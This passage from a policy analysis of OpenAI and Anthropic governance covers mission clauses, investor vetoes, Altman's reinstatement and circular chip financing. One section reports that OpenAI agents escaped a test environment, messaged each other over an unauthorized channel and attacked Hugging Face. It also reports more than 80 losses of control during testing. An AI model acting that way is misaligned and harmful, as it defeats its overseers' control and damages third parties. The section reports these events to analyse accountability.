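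Clause 3 preserves the mission "as currently codified" in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI can't amend by rewording a tax form. The form also covers a year that ended before the MOU existed. OpenAI would therefore have breached clause 3 only if it had also changed the legal mission, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of that. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence.

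OpenAI had also edited the tax-form wording many times before. Willison's year-by-year comparison of the forms shows that in 2018 OpenAI deleted a passage about sharing its plans openly. The forms are some evidence of how OpenAI wants people to see it, but they are a poor guide to its legal duties.

The scholar argues more convincingly that it is hard to hold directors to a safety duty the mission statement doesn't mention. Clause 8 addresses much of this problem by requiring directors to put the mission first in safety matters, but they still have to decide what a mission to benefit humanity entails.

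Clause 3 also has a weakness that the critics don't mention. It fixes the Foundation's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", so the Foundation might amend it later. Because the two missions must be identical, OpenAI Group would then have to change its own as well, and the attorney general would get his 21 days' notice.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel since May. In late June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.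 It didn't learn that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had reported the attack.

The power to halt releases couldn't have prevented any of this, because OpenAI was testing the models internally. The SSC's broader oversight of development might have, if OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It is unknown whether OpenAI did. The company has said only that the SSC is overseeing the investigation.

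Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with clause 8 because of the attack and other incidents. The suspicion is fair, but the attack doesn't prove a breach. Clause 8 binds directors, and staff seem to have made the known decisions to keep testing. Proving a breach would require evidence that directors weighed shareholders' profits when they decided how to supervise that testing.

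OpenAI's later conduct counts somewhat in its favor. In August it slowed some of its most advanced training, according to its policy newsletter. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In November it announced that four outside organizations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). But after such a public failure, shareholders also had reasons to want caution, so these steps don't show which interest the directors put first.

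Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all these incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

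The state wants a court to order better monitoring and secure testing environments, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The state could try to count many more violations, such as one for each misled user. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. Any money the Foundation had to pay would come from charitable assets that his office is supposed to protect.

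OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint has some basis, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

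Bonta also had a reason to be lenient with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to the two companies, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

Bonta could have brought the suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, without the MOU. The MOU should have helped him learn about the problem, because clause 18 entitles his office to timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet he resorted to a subpoena and, by his account, received mostly public material and redacted messages. If that account is accurate, he learned much less about OpenAI's testing from the regular meetings than he needed to.

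## What investors can require in private funding rounds

Before paying, an investor can ask a developer for almost anything, including regular access to the kind of internal testing records that Bonta had to subpoena. Investors in frontier AI developers have gained a lot of influence through conditions on their funding, often without holding any votes, but they have used it mainly to protect their returns.

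### How investors gain influence

The table describes the usual terms in US private financing, though an investor and a company can agree on something different.

| Term | What the investor gets | What usually happens at a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on major decisions, including who runs the company | Ends, unless the company agrees to a new right to nominate directors |
| Board observer | Attendance at meetings and access to confidential papers, but no vote | Ends |
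| Veto over listed actions | Power to block named steps, such as a merger or a change to the charter | Ends when the investor's special shares turn into ordinary ones |
| Information rights | Regular accounts and budgets, sometimes a right to inspect records | Ends; the investor relies on public reports |
| Conversion trigger | An event that turns a loan or special shares into ordinary shares | The listing itself is often the trigger |
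| Side letter | Extra promises to one investor, which other investors may never see | Depends on the wording; many lapse |
| Commercial contract | A licence, a share of revenue or a supply agreement | Continues |

Most of an investor's power over governance therefore ends at a listing. That power can last if it is attached to a class of shares that never converts, such as the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares. A company and a large shareholder can also sign a new agreement that stays in force after the listing. Delaware, where both OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated, amended its corporation law in 2024 to explicitly allow a company to promise a shareholder that it won't take certain actions without the shareholder's consent.

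### Microsoft's veto over the recapitalization

Investors in OpenAI's capped-profit company had no votes on management decisions, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft could still block the recapitalization because its first $1 billion investment came with approval rights. GeekWire, a technology news site, found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. According to the memo, the rights covered "Major Decisions", including mergers, payments to investors and changes to the company's structure.

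These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which implies that everyone else had put in only about $176 million. An investor loses this kind of veto once the others have contributed more than it has, so an investor that wants a lasting veto should be named in the contract as its holder.

Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation. Piedmont Exedra's trial coverage (2026) described a narrower right to participate in major decisions that affected Microsoft's commercial use of the technology. Wetter's testimony is more specific about the recapitalization, and OpenAI behaved as though it needed Microsoft's agreement. According to Bass and Ghaffary's *Microsoft is key holdout for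 OpenAI restructuring plan*, Microsoft was the only investor OpenAI was negotiating with in May 2025. The talks continued into the autumn as SoftBank's deadline approached.

Much of the argument was about price. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 court ruling published by FindLaw, lists the caps on Microsoft's returns: $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. The caps total $92 billion, and the last was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

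Microsoft's claim on OpenAI was capped at $92 billion, so Microsoft gained from a low valuation, which would make that claim a larger share of the company. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. The full $92 billion would be 52% of the company at a valuation of $177 billion but 26% at $353 billion. The two sides settled on 32.5%, and shares issued to newer investors diluted that to about 27%.

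The ruling also helps in judging whether the charity got a fair price. It puts the original cap on other investors' profits at more than $250 billion, which they had to receive before the nonprofit shared in the rest. If the total cap had still been $250 billion in 2025, the nonprofit's old claim to everything above it would have been worth more than a 26% stake once OpenAI's value passed about $340 billion. The recapitalization valued OpenAI at $500 billion. But later investors had caps of their own, so the total in 2025 was higher by an unknown amount.

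### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

The table compares the earlier arrangement with the terms that Microsoft announced in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and amended in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI has defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
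| Microsoft's financial claim | Capped returns | About 27% of the equity, uncapped | Still a major shareholder |
| Rights to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, ending at AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | No longer affects the revenue share |
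| Cloud computing | Microsoft has first refusal on new business | No first refusal; OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Continue until AGI | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft used its veto partly to remove a limit on its own access to advanced AI. The original arrangement would have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to OpenAI's most powerful systems. It also let OpenAI cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI early, which worried Microsoft, according to Fortune.

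The change may concentrate power or spread it. OpenAI's leaders can't keep the technology to themselves if Microsoft also has rights to it, but Microsoft is one of the world's largest companies and has its own reasons to seek dominance. The October agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever came first, and counted models meant only for internal use as research. That made it harder for OpenAI's leaders to have exclusive use of a model, but the protection would have ended at AGI, when exclusive use would be most dangerous.

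The AGI terms lasted only until April 2026, when an amendment made OpenAI's payments independent of its technological progress. Willison pointed out at the time that the companies had said in February that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Between February and April, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which combined a $50 billion investment with purchases of Amazon's chips, but it took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The summary of the amendment doesn't mention research rights, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has any claim to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

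Neither summary mentions a continuing veto over OpenAI's structure, so Microsoft may have traded away its strongest right in 2025. It still has a great deal of commercial influence. OpenAI brought in $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). But Microsoft also depends on this business and would hurt itself by cutting OpenAI off. Its stake in OpenAI had meanwhile fallen to 24% (Infobae, 2026, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*).

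None of the published terms limits who controls OpenAI or who inside it may use the strongest models. Microsoft was in about the best bargaining position an investor can hope for, because OpenAI faced a deadline and needed consent that only Microsoft could give. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company's responsibility was to its shareholders and that it negotiated the best deal it could.

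### How investors helped to reinstate Sam Altman

Investors can also weaken an existing check. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, using the kind of removal power that limits a chief executive. The directors didn't consult Microsoft, which heard the news minutes before Altman did and had no vote with which to reverse the decision.

Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. Within about a day, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to take in Altman's team. Nadella later confirmed that the company had put the cost at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the pay and shares the employees would have given up. The offer meant they had much less to lose by threatening to resign.

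The investment firm Thrive Capital could also apply pressure because it was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Taipei Times (2023) reported that Thrive hadn't yet sent the money and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions. Many employees therefore had a personal financial reason to want him back. Other venture investors considered suing, but Fortune (2023) reported that they had few options.

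After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft was willing to see him return if the board resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent a repeat, according to people who spoke to BNN Bloomberg. The board took him back five days after the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss him, testified in 2026 that he reversed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

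The trial also showed that Microsoft had been closely involved in choosing the new board. Altman texted its executives about candidates. GeekWire reported from the unredacted messages that the executives opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety had been the problem.

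Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. The economist Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him too risky a choice. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his views. Musk's side also selected the exhibits to support its case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. It therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached their duty to the charity or whether Microsoft had helped them.

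The board had weakened its position by not explaining the dismissal. Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the board's public statement. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and some would probably have left even without an offer from Microsoft. But the offer and the pending share sale made it far easier for almost everyone to take his side, and the directors had no comparable way to reassure the staff.

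Meyer (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* that OpenAI's enlarged board was to have no seats for investors. Microsoft instead became an observer, which let it attend meetings and see confidential information without voting, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). Microsoft gave up that position in July 2024.

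### Why investors rarely ask for conditions on power

When many investors want to join a round, the developer decides who gets shares, and an investor that makes unusual demands may get none. Suppose an investor is considering whether to ask for a governance condition that would make the company more valuable by a fraction b. The company accepts with probability a. With probability p, the request costs the investor its place in the round, and with it an extra return g over its next best investment. Asking pays only if:

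a × b > p × g

As an illustration, if a condition would add 1% to the company's value, there is a 10% chance that the company accepts it, and the extra return is 50%, the investor should ask for it only if the risk of losing its place in the round is below 0.2%. For a lead investor with a 50% chance of getting the condition accepted, the limit is 1%. In a popular round, therefore, an investor should risk very little to ask for a condition.

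The amount invested cancels out of the comparison, so large investors are in a better position only because the developer is more likely to listen to them and less able to replace them. Harm to people outside the company enters the formula only if it reduces the company's value.

OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026 valued it at $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, so all the other investors supplied only about 10% of the money. Even if those investors had all demanded the same condition, they might have had little influence. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's $50 billion bought roughly 5% of the company. At the round's valuation, $1 billion would buy about 0.1%, a stake that hardly justifies the cost of monitoring a complicated condition.

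Similarly, all the investors in Anthropic's $65 billion private round before its listing together bought only about 7% of the company. Now that Anthropic has listed, a new investor could still seek special terms by lending it money or buying a large block of shares privately, but Anthropic could instead sell shares on the public market without granting such terms.

Investors may also worry about losing access to later rounds. OpenAI has continued to raise private money since March. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Musk's xAI alleged in court that OpenAI had told its investors not to back competitors, but the judge found that xAI's only evidence was newspaper articles, with no statement from any investor.

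Fund managers and pension trustees generally have a legal duty to act in their clients' financial interests. They can easily reconcile that duty with a condition that protects the company's long-term value, but it is harder to justify one that mainly protects the public. Large pension funds have a better argument for such a condition than most investors, because they own shares across the whole economy and would suffer if one developer came to dominate it.

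Pension funds objected to Musk's control of SpaceX shortly before its listing, but SpaceX listed with his control intact. The funds had little bargaining power by then because plenty of other buyers wanted the shares. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 round had much more bargaining power and used it to push for fewer limits on profit.

### Terms that a lead investor could obtain

A lead investor negotiates the terms of a round and usually supplies a large part of the money. One that wanted to limit the concentration of power could model its first requests on rights that OpenAI has already granted for commercial reasons. Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI full-time, rising later to one for every ten OpenAI employees. A lead investor could ask for independent assessors to have similar access, with a duty to report on who uses the strongest models and for what purpose.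 Putting OpenAI's existing arrangement with four outside assessors into a contract would also make it harder to end.

The investor could also ask for a veto over a short list of actions. At OpenAI, the list should include giving one customer exclusive use of the best model and any surrender of the Foundation's Class N shares. The Foundation would have to be a party to the contract and agree to the veto over its shares. Microsoft's example suggests that an investor may eventually consent in exchange for better commercial terms, so it would be safer to require an independent trustee's consent as well, and to name both the investor and the trustee in the contract so that later rounds can't dilute the veto.

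If the investor pays in stages, the contract could require the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to confirm in writing, before each payment, that he had received all the information he had asked for. A well-run company would find this condition easy to meet. But a developer with other sources of money might refuse to let a committee chair delay billions of dollars, so the investor might have to settle for withholding only a small part of each payment until he confirms.

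Investors should make promises too, as the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 showed. An investor could agree to keep funding the developer, and to go ahead with any planned purchase of employees' shares, even if the board dismisses the chief executive. A cloud provider could likewise promise to maintain its service. These promises would make it less risky for boards to use their removal power. The developer would have little reason to object to more reliable funding, and a chief executive who objected would have to explain why.

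A lead investor is unlikely to win the right to appoint directors at OpenAI, where only the Foundation can appoint them, or to persuade Anthropic's founders to give up their special share. An investor supplying about a quarter of a round could more realistically obtain information rights, outside assessors and a narrow veto. All of these need a clause continuing them after a stock listing, because at OpenAI they could otherwise end as early as 2027.

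## Chip and cloud suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the biggest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them chips or computing power. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money, or a larger sum, on the supplier's products. Such a deal can give the supplier more influence than an ordinary investor has, because the developer needs its machines as well as its money. It can also leave the supplier with so much at stake in the developer that it won't risk using that influence.

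### Following one dollar

Suppose a chipmaker pays a developer one dollar for new shares. The chipmaker has swapped cash for shares, so it records neither revenue nor an expense. The developer then spends the dollar on the chipmaker's chips, and the chipmaker records a dollar of revenue. If the chips cost 30 cents to make, the chipmaker has in effect paid 30 cents for a dollar's worth of shares. The developer gets the chips without taking on debt, but its earlier shareholders own a smaller part of it.

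If the chipmaker had chips to spare, a dollar's worth of shares cost it 30 cents. If another customer was waiting to pay cash for those chips, the shares cost it the full dollar, because it gave up that sale.

Developers often promise to spend several times what the supplier invests. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker sells $90 billion of chips a year to other customers and invests $10 billion in a developer. The developer promises to buy $10 billion of its chips a year for four years.

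| | At signing | End of year 1 | End of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's total cash gain or loss from the deal | −$10 billion | −$3 billion | +$18 billion |
| Developer's share of the chipmaker's annual revenue | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| What the developer still has to buy | $40 billion | $30 billion | $0 |
| Money the developer has had to find elsewhere | $0 | $0 | $30 billion |

In the first year, the chipmaker's revenue is 11% higher than it would have been without the deal, and the whole increase comes from its own money. From the second year, the developer has to find $10 billion a year from customers, lenders or new investors. Accountants usually don't count a promise to buy as debt until the supplier delivers, but it still binds the developer. The developer can't easily switch suppliers, because it would still have to buy everything it promised to. If the developer fails after one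 year, the chipmaker is left with worthless shares, a cash loss of $3 billion and 10% less revenue.

Critics compare these deals to the dot-com bubble. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) quotes a JPMorgan strategist, Stephanie Aliaga, who thinks today's companies have more capital and clearer ways to earn money than dot-com companies did. She also warns that nobody knows how long the equipment will stay useful. If it becomes outdated quickly, a developer may still be paying for chips after better ones have replaced them.

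### Five ways to finance a customer

| Form | How it works | What the supplier can lose if the developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equity for purchases | The supplier buys shares in the developer, which buys its products | The value of its shares, and future sales |
| Warrants for purchases | The developer earns shares in the supplier by buying its products | Future sales |
| Cloud credits | The supplier pays for its stake with computing time instead of cash | The value of its stake |
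| Leases | The supplier provides equipment and the developer pays rent | Unpaid rent, less what the equipment earns elsewhere |
| Guarantees | The supplier promises to cover some of a landlord's or lender's losses | Whatever it has to pay under the guarantee |

In a November 2025 deal that exchanged equity for purchases, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025).

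In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips for up to six gigawatts of data centers and gave it warrants for 160 million AMD shares, then worth more than $26 billion. OpenAI can buy the shares for a cent each as it deploys the chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. Industry executives estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity can cost $20 billion to $25 billion, according to InfoCom. At that rate, six gigawatts would cost $120 billion to $150 billion, and the warrants would amount to a discount of about a fifth. They also give OpenAI an interest in AMD's success, whereas most circular deals give the supplier a stake in the customer.

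Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI is more complicated. SB Energy, whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI itself, is building a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, explains that if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, Nvidia will generally pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what SB Energy recovers by reletting or selling the building:

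payment = guaranteed minimum − amount recovered

If the minimum for one building were $12 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $5 billion. The total for all the buildings can't exceed $105 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise would be worth least if OpenAI were insolvent. A collapse in demand that bankrupted OpenAI would probably also make the buildings hard to relet, so Nvidia could face large payments on several buildings at once.

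### What became of the main deals

Some of the largest announcements never became contracts. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in ten instalments, while OpenAI would build up to ten gigawatts of data centers and buy millions of Nvidia's chips. The agreement was only a letter of intent, according to Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

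That purchase doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy any chips, according to Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the company probably wouldn't invest the $100 billion because OpenAI would list its shares. But in August OpenAI again committed to using Nvidia's systems, this time to fill the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus, with limited exceptions.

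The table separates what the companies signed from what they only announced.

| Deal | Amount | Binding? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 plan for OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | No, a letter of intent | Abandoned |
| Nvidia's shares in OpenAI | $30 billion | Yes | Part of the March 2026 funding round |
| Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's leases | Up to $105 billion | Yes, if OpenAI defaults | Signed; none expected to take effect before 2028 |
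| AMD's warrants to OpenAI | 160 million AMD shares | Yes, but OpenAI has to earn them | Depends on OpenAI's purchases and AMD's share price |
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | The first $15 billion; the other $35 billion depends on conditions being met | Part of the March 2026 round; OpenAI also buys Amazon's chips |
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | $13 billion, with an option on $20 billion more | The $13 billion is paid; the rest is Amazon's choice | Amazon also offers up to $15 billion of financing |
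| Anthropic's purchases from Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Yes, whatever Anthropic uses | In force |
| Anthropic's purchases from SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Only in part | Either side can soon cancel |
| Suppliers' purchase of Anthropic shares | $26 billion | Yes | Took place alongside the listing |

Of Anthropic's two largest dollar figures in this table, the Amazon figure is a minimum and the SpaceX figure is a maximum. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon, it has to pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract, according to Mint's *Explained*. The SpaceX contract would cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Anthropic's filing as quoted by Hindustan Times. But after initial periods that end in January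 and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onward. As far as is known, SpaceX hasn't invested in Anthropic in return, so this is an ordinary purchase between competitors rather than a circular deal.

Totals that add such contracts together are easy to misread. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds minimums, maximums and estimates to get $782 billion to $807 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* breaks down an earlier total more usefully, reporting that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity.

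Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google and Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. Together they received about 2.4% of the company. Google's $10 billion counted toward an investment it had already promised, according to the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

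Money that Nvidia invests in a customer can also return to Nvidia through other companies. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Microsoft and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, under contracts worth roughly $250 billion if they all run to term. Anthropic could therefore use Nvidia's investment to pay SpaceX, which could then spend the money on more Nvidia chips. The contracts between Nvidia and Anthropic would not show this.

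### Who gains bargaining power?

A supplier has the stronger bargaining position while computing power is scarce. Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its capacity, so a late delivery reduces its sales or research. Cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and may use that knowledge when deciding how much capacity to give it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

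SpaceX has gained the most from this scarcity. Anthropic's original contract, signed in May 2026, was worth nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). At the new monthly rate, SpaceX would receive $37 billion a year. That is more than a third of what Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost at full delivery, which Tom's Hardware estimates at $103 billion a year. Musk's power to withdraw capacity from a competitor is therefore much greater than it was in May. If computing power became plentiful, though, the same clause would favor Anthropic, which could threaten to leave for a cheaper supplier.

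A supplier's large investment in a customer gives the customer bargaining power. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $190.4 billion in its accounts for June 2026, according to INDmoney. The Tech Portal says only that the stake was worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Even at $100 billion, a dispute that reduced Anthropic's value by 5% would cost Amazon $5 billion, nearly half of Anthropic's average minimum payments of $11 billion a year. Amazon has also built a data center campus, Rainier, specifically for Anthropic's models. Both the stake and the campus would make it expensive for Amazon to refuse Anthropic something important.

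OpenAI could gain a similar hold over Nvidia from 2028. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia might rather lend it a few billion dollars than pay much more under the guarantees. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by November 2026 and expected the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in January 2028. Until then, OpenAI's need for the guarantees probably gives Nvidia more bargaining power than the risk of having to pay gives OpenAI. Nvidia's shareholders also limit how much of this risk it can take on. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share price fell 5% after early reports of a $250 billion guarantee.

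Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any one supplier by writing software that spreads its work across four kinds of chips. It also plans to lease more equipment directly and have partners provide only the buildings, electricity and operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This would reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it, but the leases are another fixed cost. The $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom bind both sides unless one defaults, so neither company can demand better terms by threatening to cancel.

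The balance of power varies from contract to contract, but both sides of a circular deal usually gain when the developer grows, so suppliers are unlikely to demand conditions that might slow it down. These deals also give competing developers some of the same shareholders. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives three companies whose machines every smaller developer also wants a financial interest in the success of the two leaders.

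### Influence without votes

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and its stake can't exceed 12%. According to DatacenterDynamics, Google's stake was limited to 15% in 2025 and also carried no votes. Neither company had a seat on Anthropic's board or an observer at its meetings. The seven suppliers that invested at the listing received Class N shares, which also carry no votes.

Non-voting stakes suit both sides. Anthropic's founders and trust keep control, and competitors can't vote on its strategy. The suppliers attract less attention from competition authorities, since the US rules on notifying acquisitions in advance apply mainly to voting shares. They also give up little by not having votes, because no outside shareholder can outvote the people who control Anthropic.

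The cloud companies that finance Anthropic have influence over it through commercial ties. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 through their cloud platforms. In 2025 Amazon and Google alone accounted for 47%, up from 11% in 2023, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar they brought in. The cloud companies also collect many customers' payments on Anthropic's behalf. In a dispute with Anthropic, a cloud company could promote a competing model to the same customers, even without a board seat. Amazon also pays out its $15 billion of financing in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding on schedule.

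If Claude disappeared from a cloud platform, some customers would move to another that offered it. InfoCom noted that Claude was the only leading model available on all three of the largest clouds in November 2025. Voting rights would therefore add little to the suppliers' influence, but the suppliers aren't passive investors just because they lack them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

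The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, began studying these relationships before most of the current deals existed. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the staff report published in January 2025, found that the cloud companies had obtained various rights to a share of revenue, consultation and some exclusivity. It also found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

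In their report, FTC staff raised three concerns. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers. The partner developers might find it too expensive to switch suppliers. And the cloud companies might learn sensitive technical and business information that their competitors couldn't get. The staff didn't accuse any company of breaking the law or impose any conditions.

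Exclusivity has become less of a problem since then. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights at OpenAI, and both developers now use several clouds. Switching is still expensive, though, because minimum purchase commitments now tie developers to their suppliers in much of the way exclusivity did. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing commitments it couldn't cancel. Six months later, its minimum purchases alone came to $265.6 billion.

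The Justice Department soon became more lenient toward these investments. In its case against Google's search monopoly, it had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the proposal in March 2025, partly because of possible unintended consequences for the AI industry. Anthropic had opposed a forced sale, and regulators will find it hard to argue that an investment harms a developer that wants to keep it. In September 2025 the judge instead barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for several products, including its Gemini AI app.

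### Conditions that suppliers or regulators could attach

Suppliers already attach conditions to financing. Amazon could withhold one of its $5 billion portions until Anthropic met a governance requirement, as it can for a missed capacity target. Nvidia could have asked for independent audits in Ohio as well as the use of its own systems. Neither company has much commercial reason to ask for such things, so conditions that limit power are more likely to come from a regulator settling a competition case.

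A non-exclusivity condition would let developers buy from any supplier and suppliers sell to any developer. This would make it harder for one developer to buy up scarce chips or for one supplier to control a developer. But some financing might disappear, since Nvidia has less reason to guarantee a building's leases if a competitor's chips might fill it. The condition would also leave minimum purchase commitments in place. Anthropic, for example, is free to buy elsewhere but still owes Amazon $110 billion. A right to resell unused capacity, perhaps to smaller developers, would help developers meet these commitments. Suppliers would object that they were losing sales and would no longer know who was using their machines.

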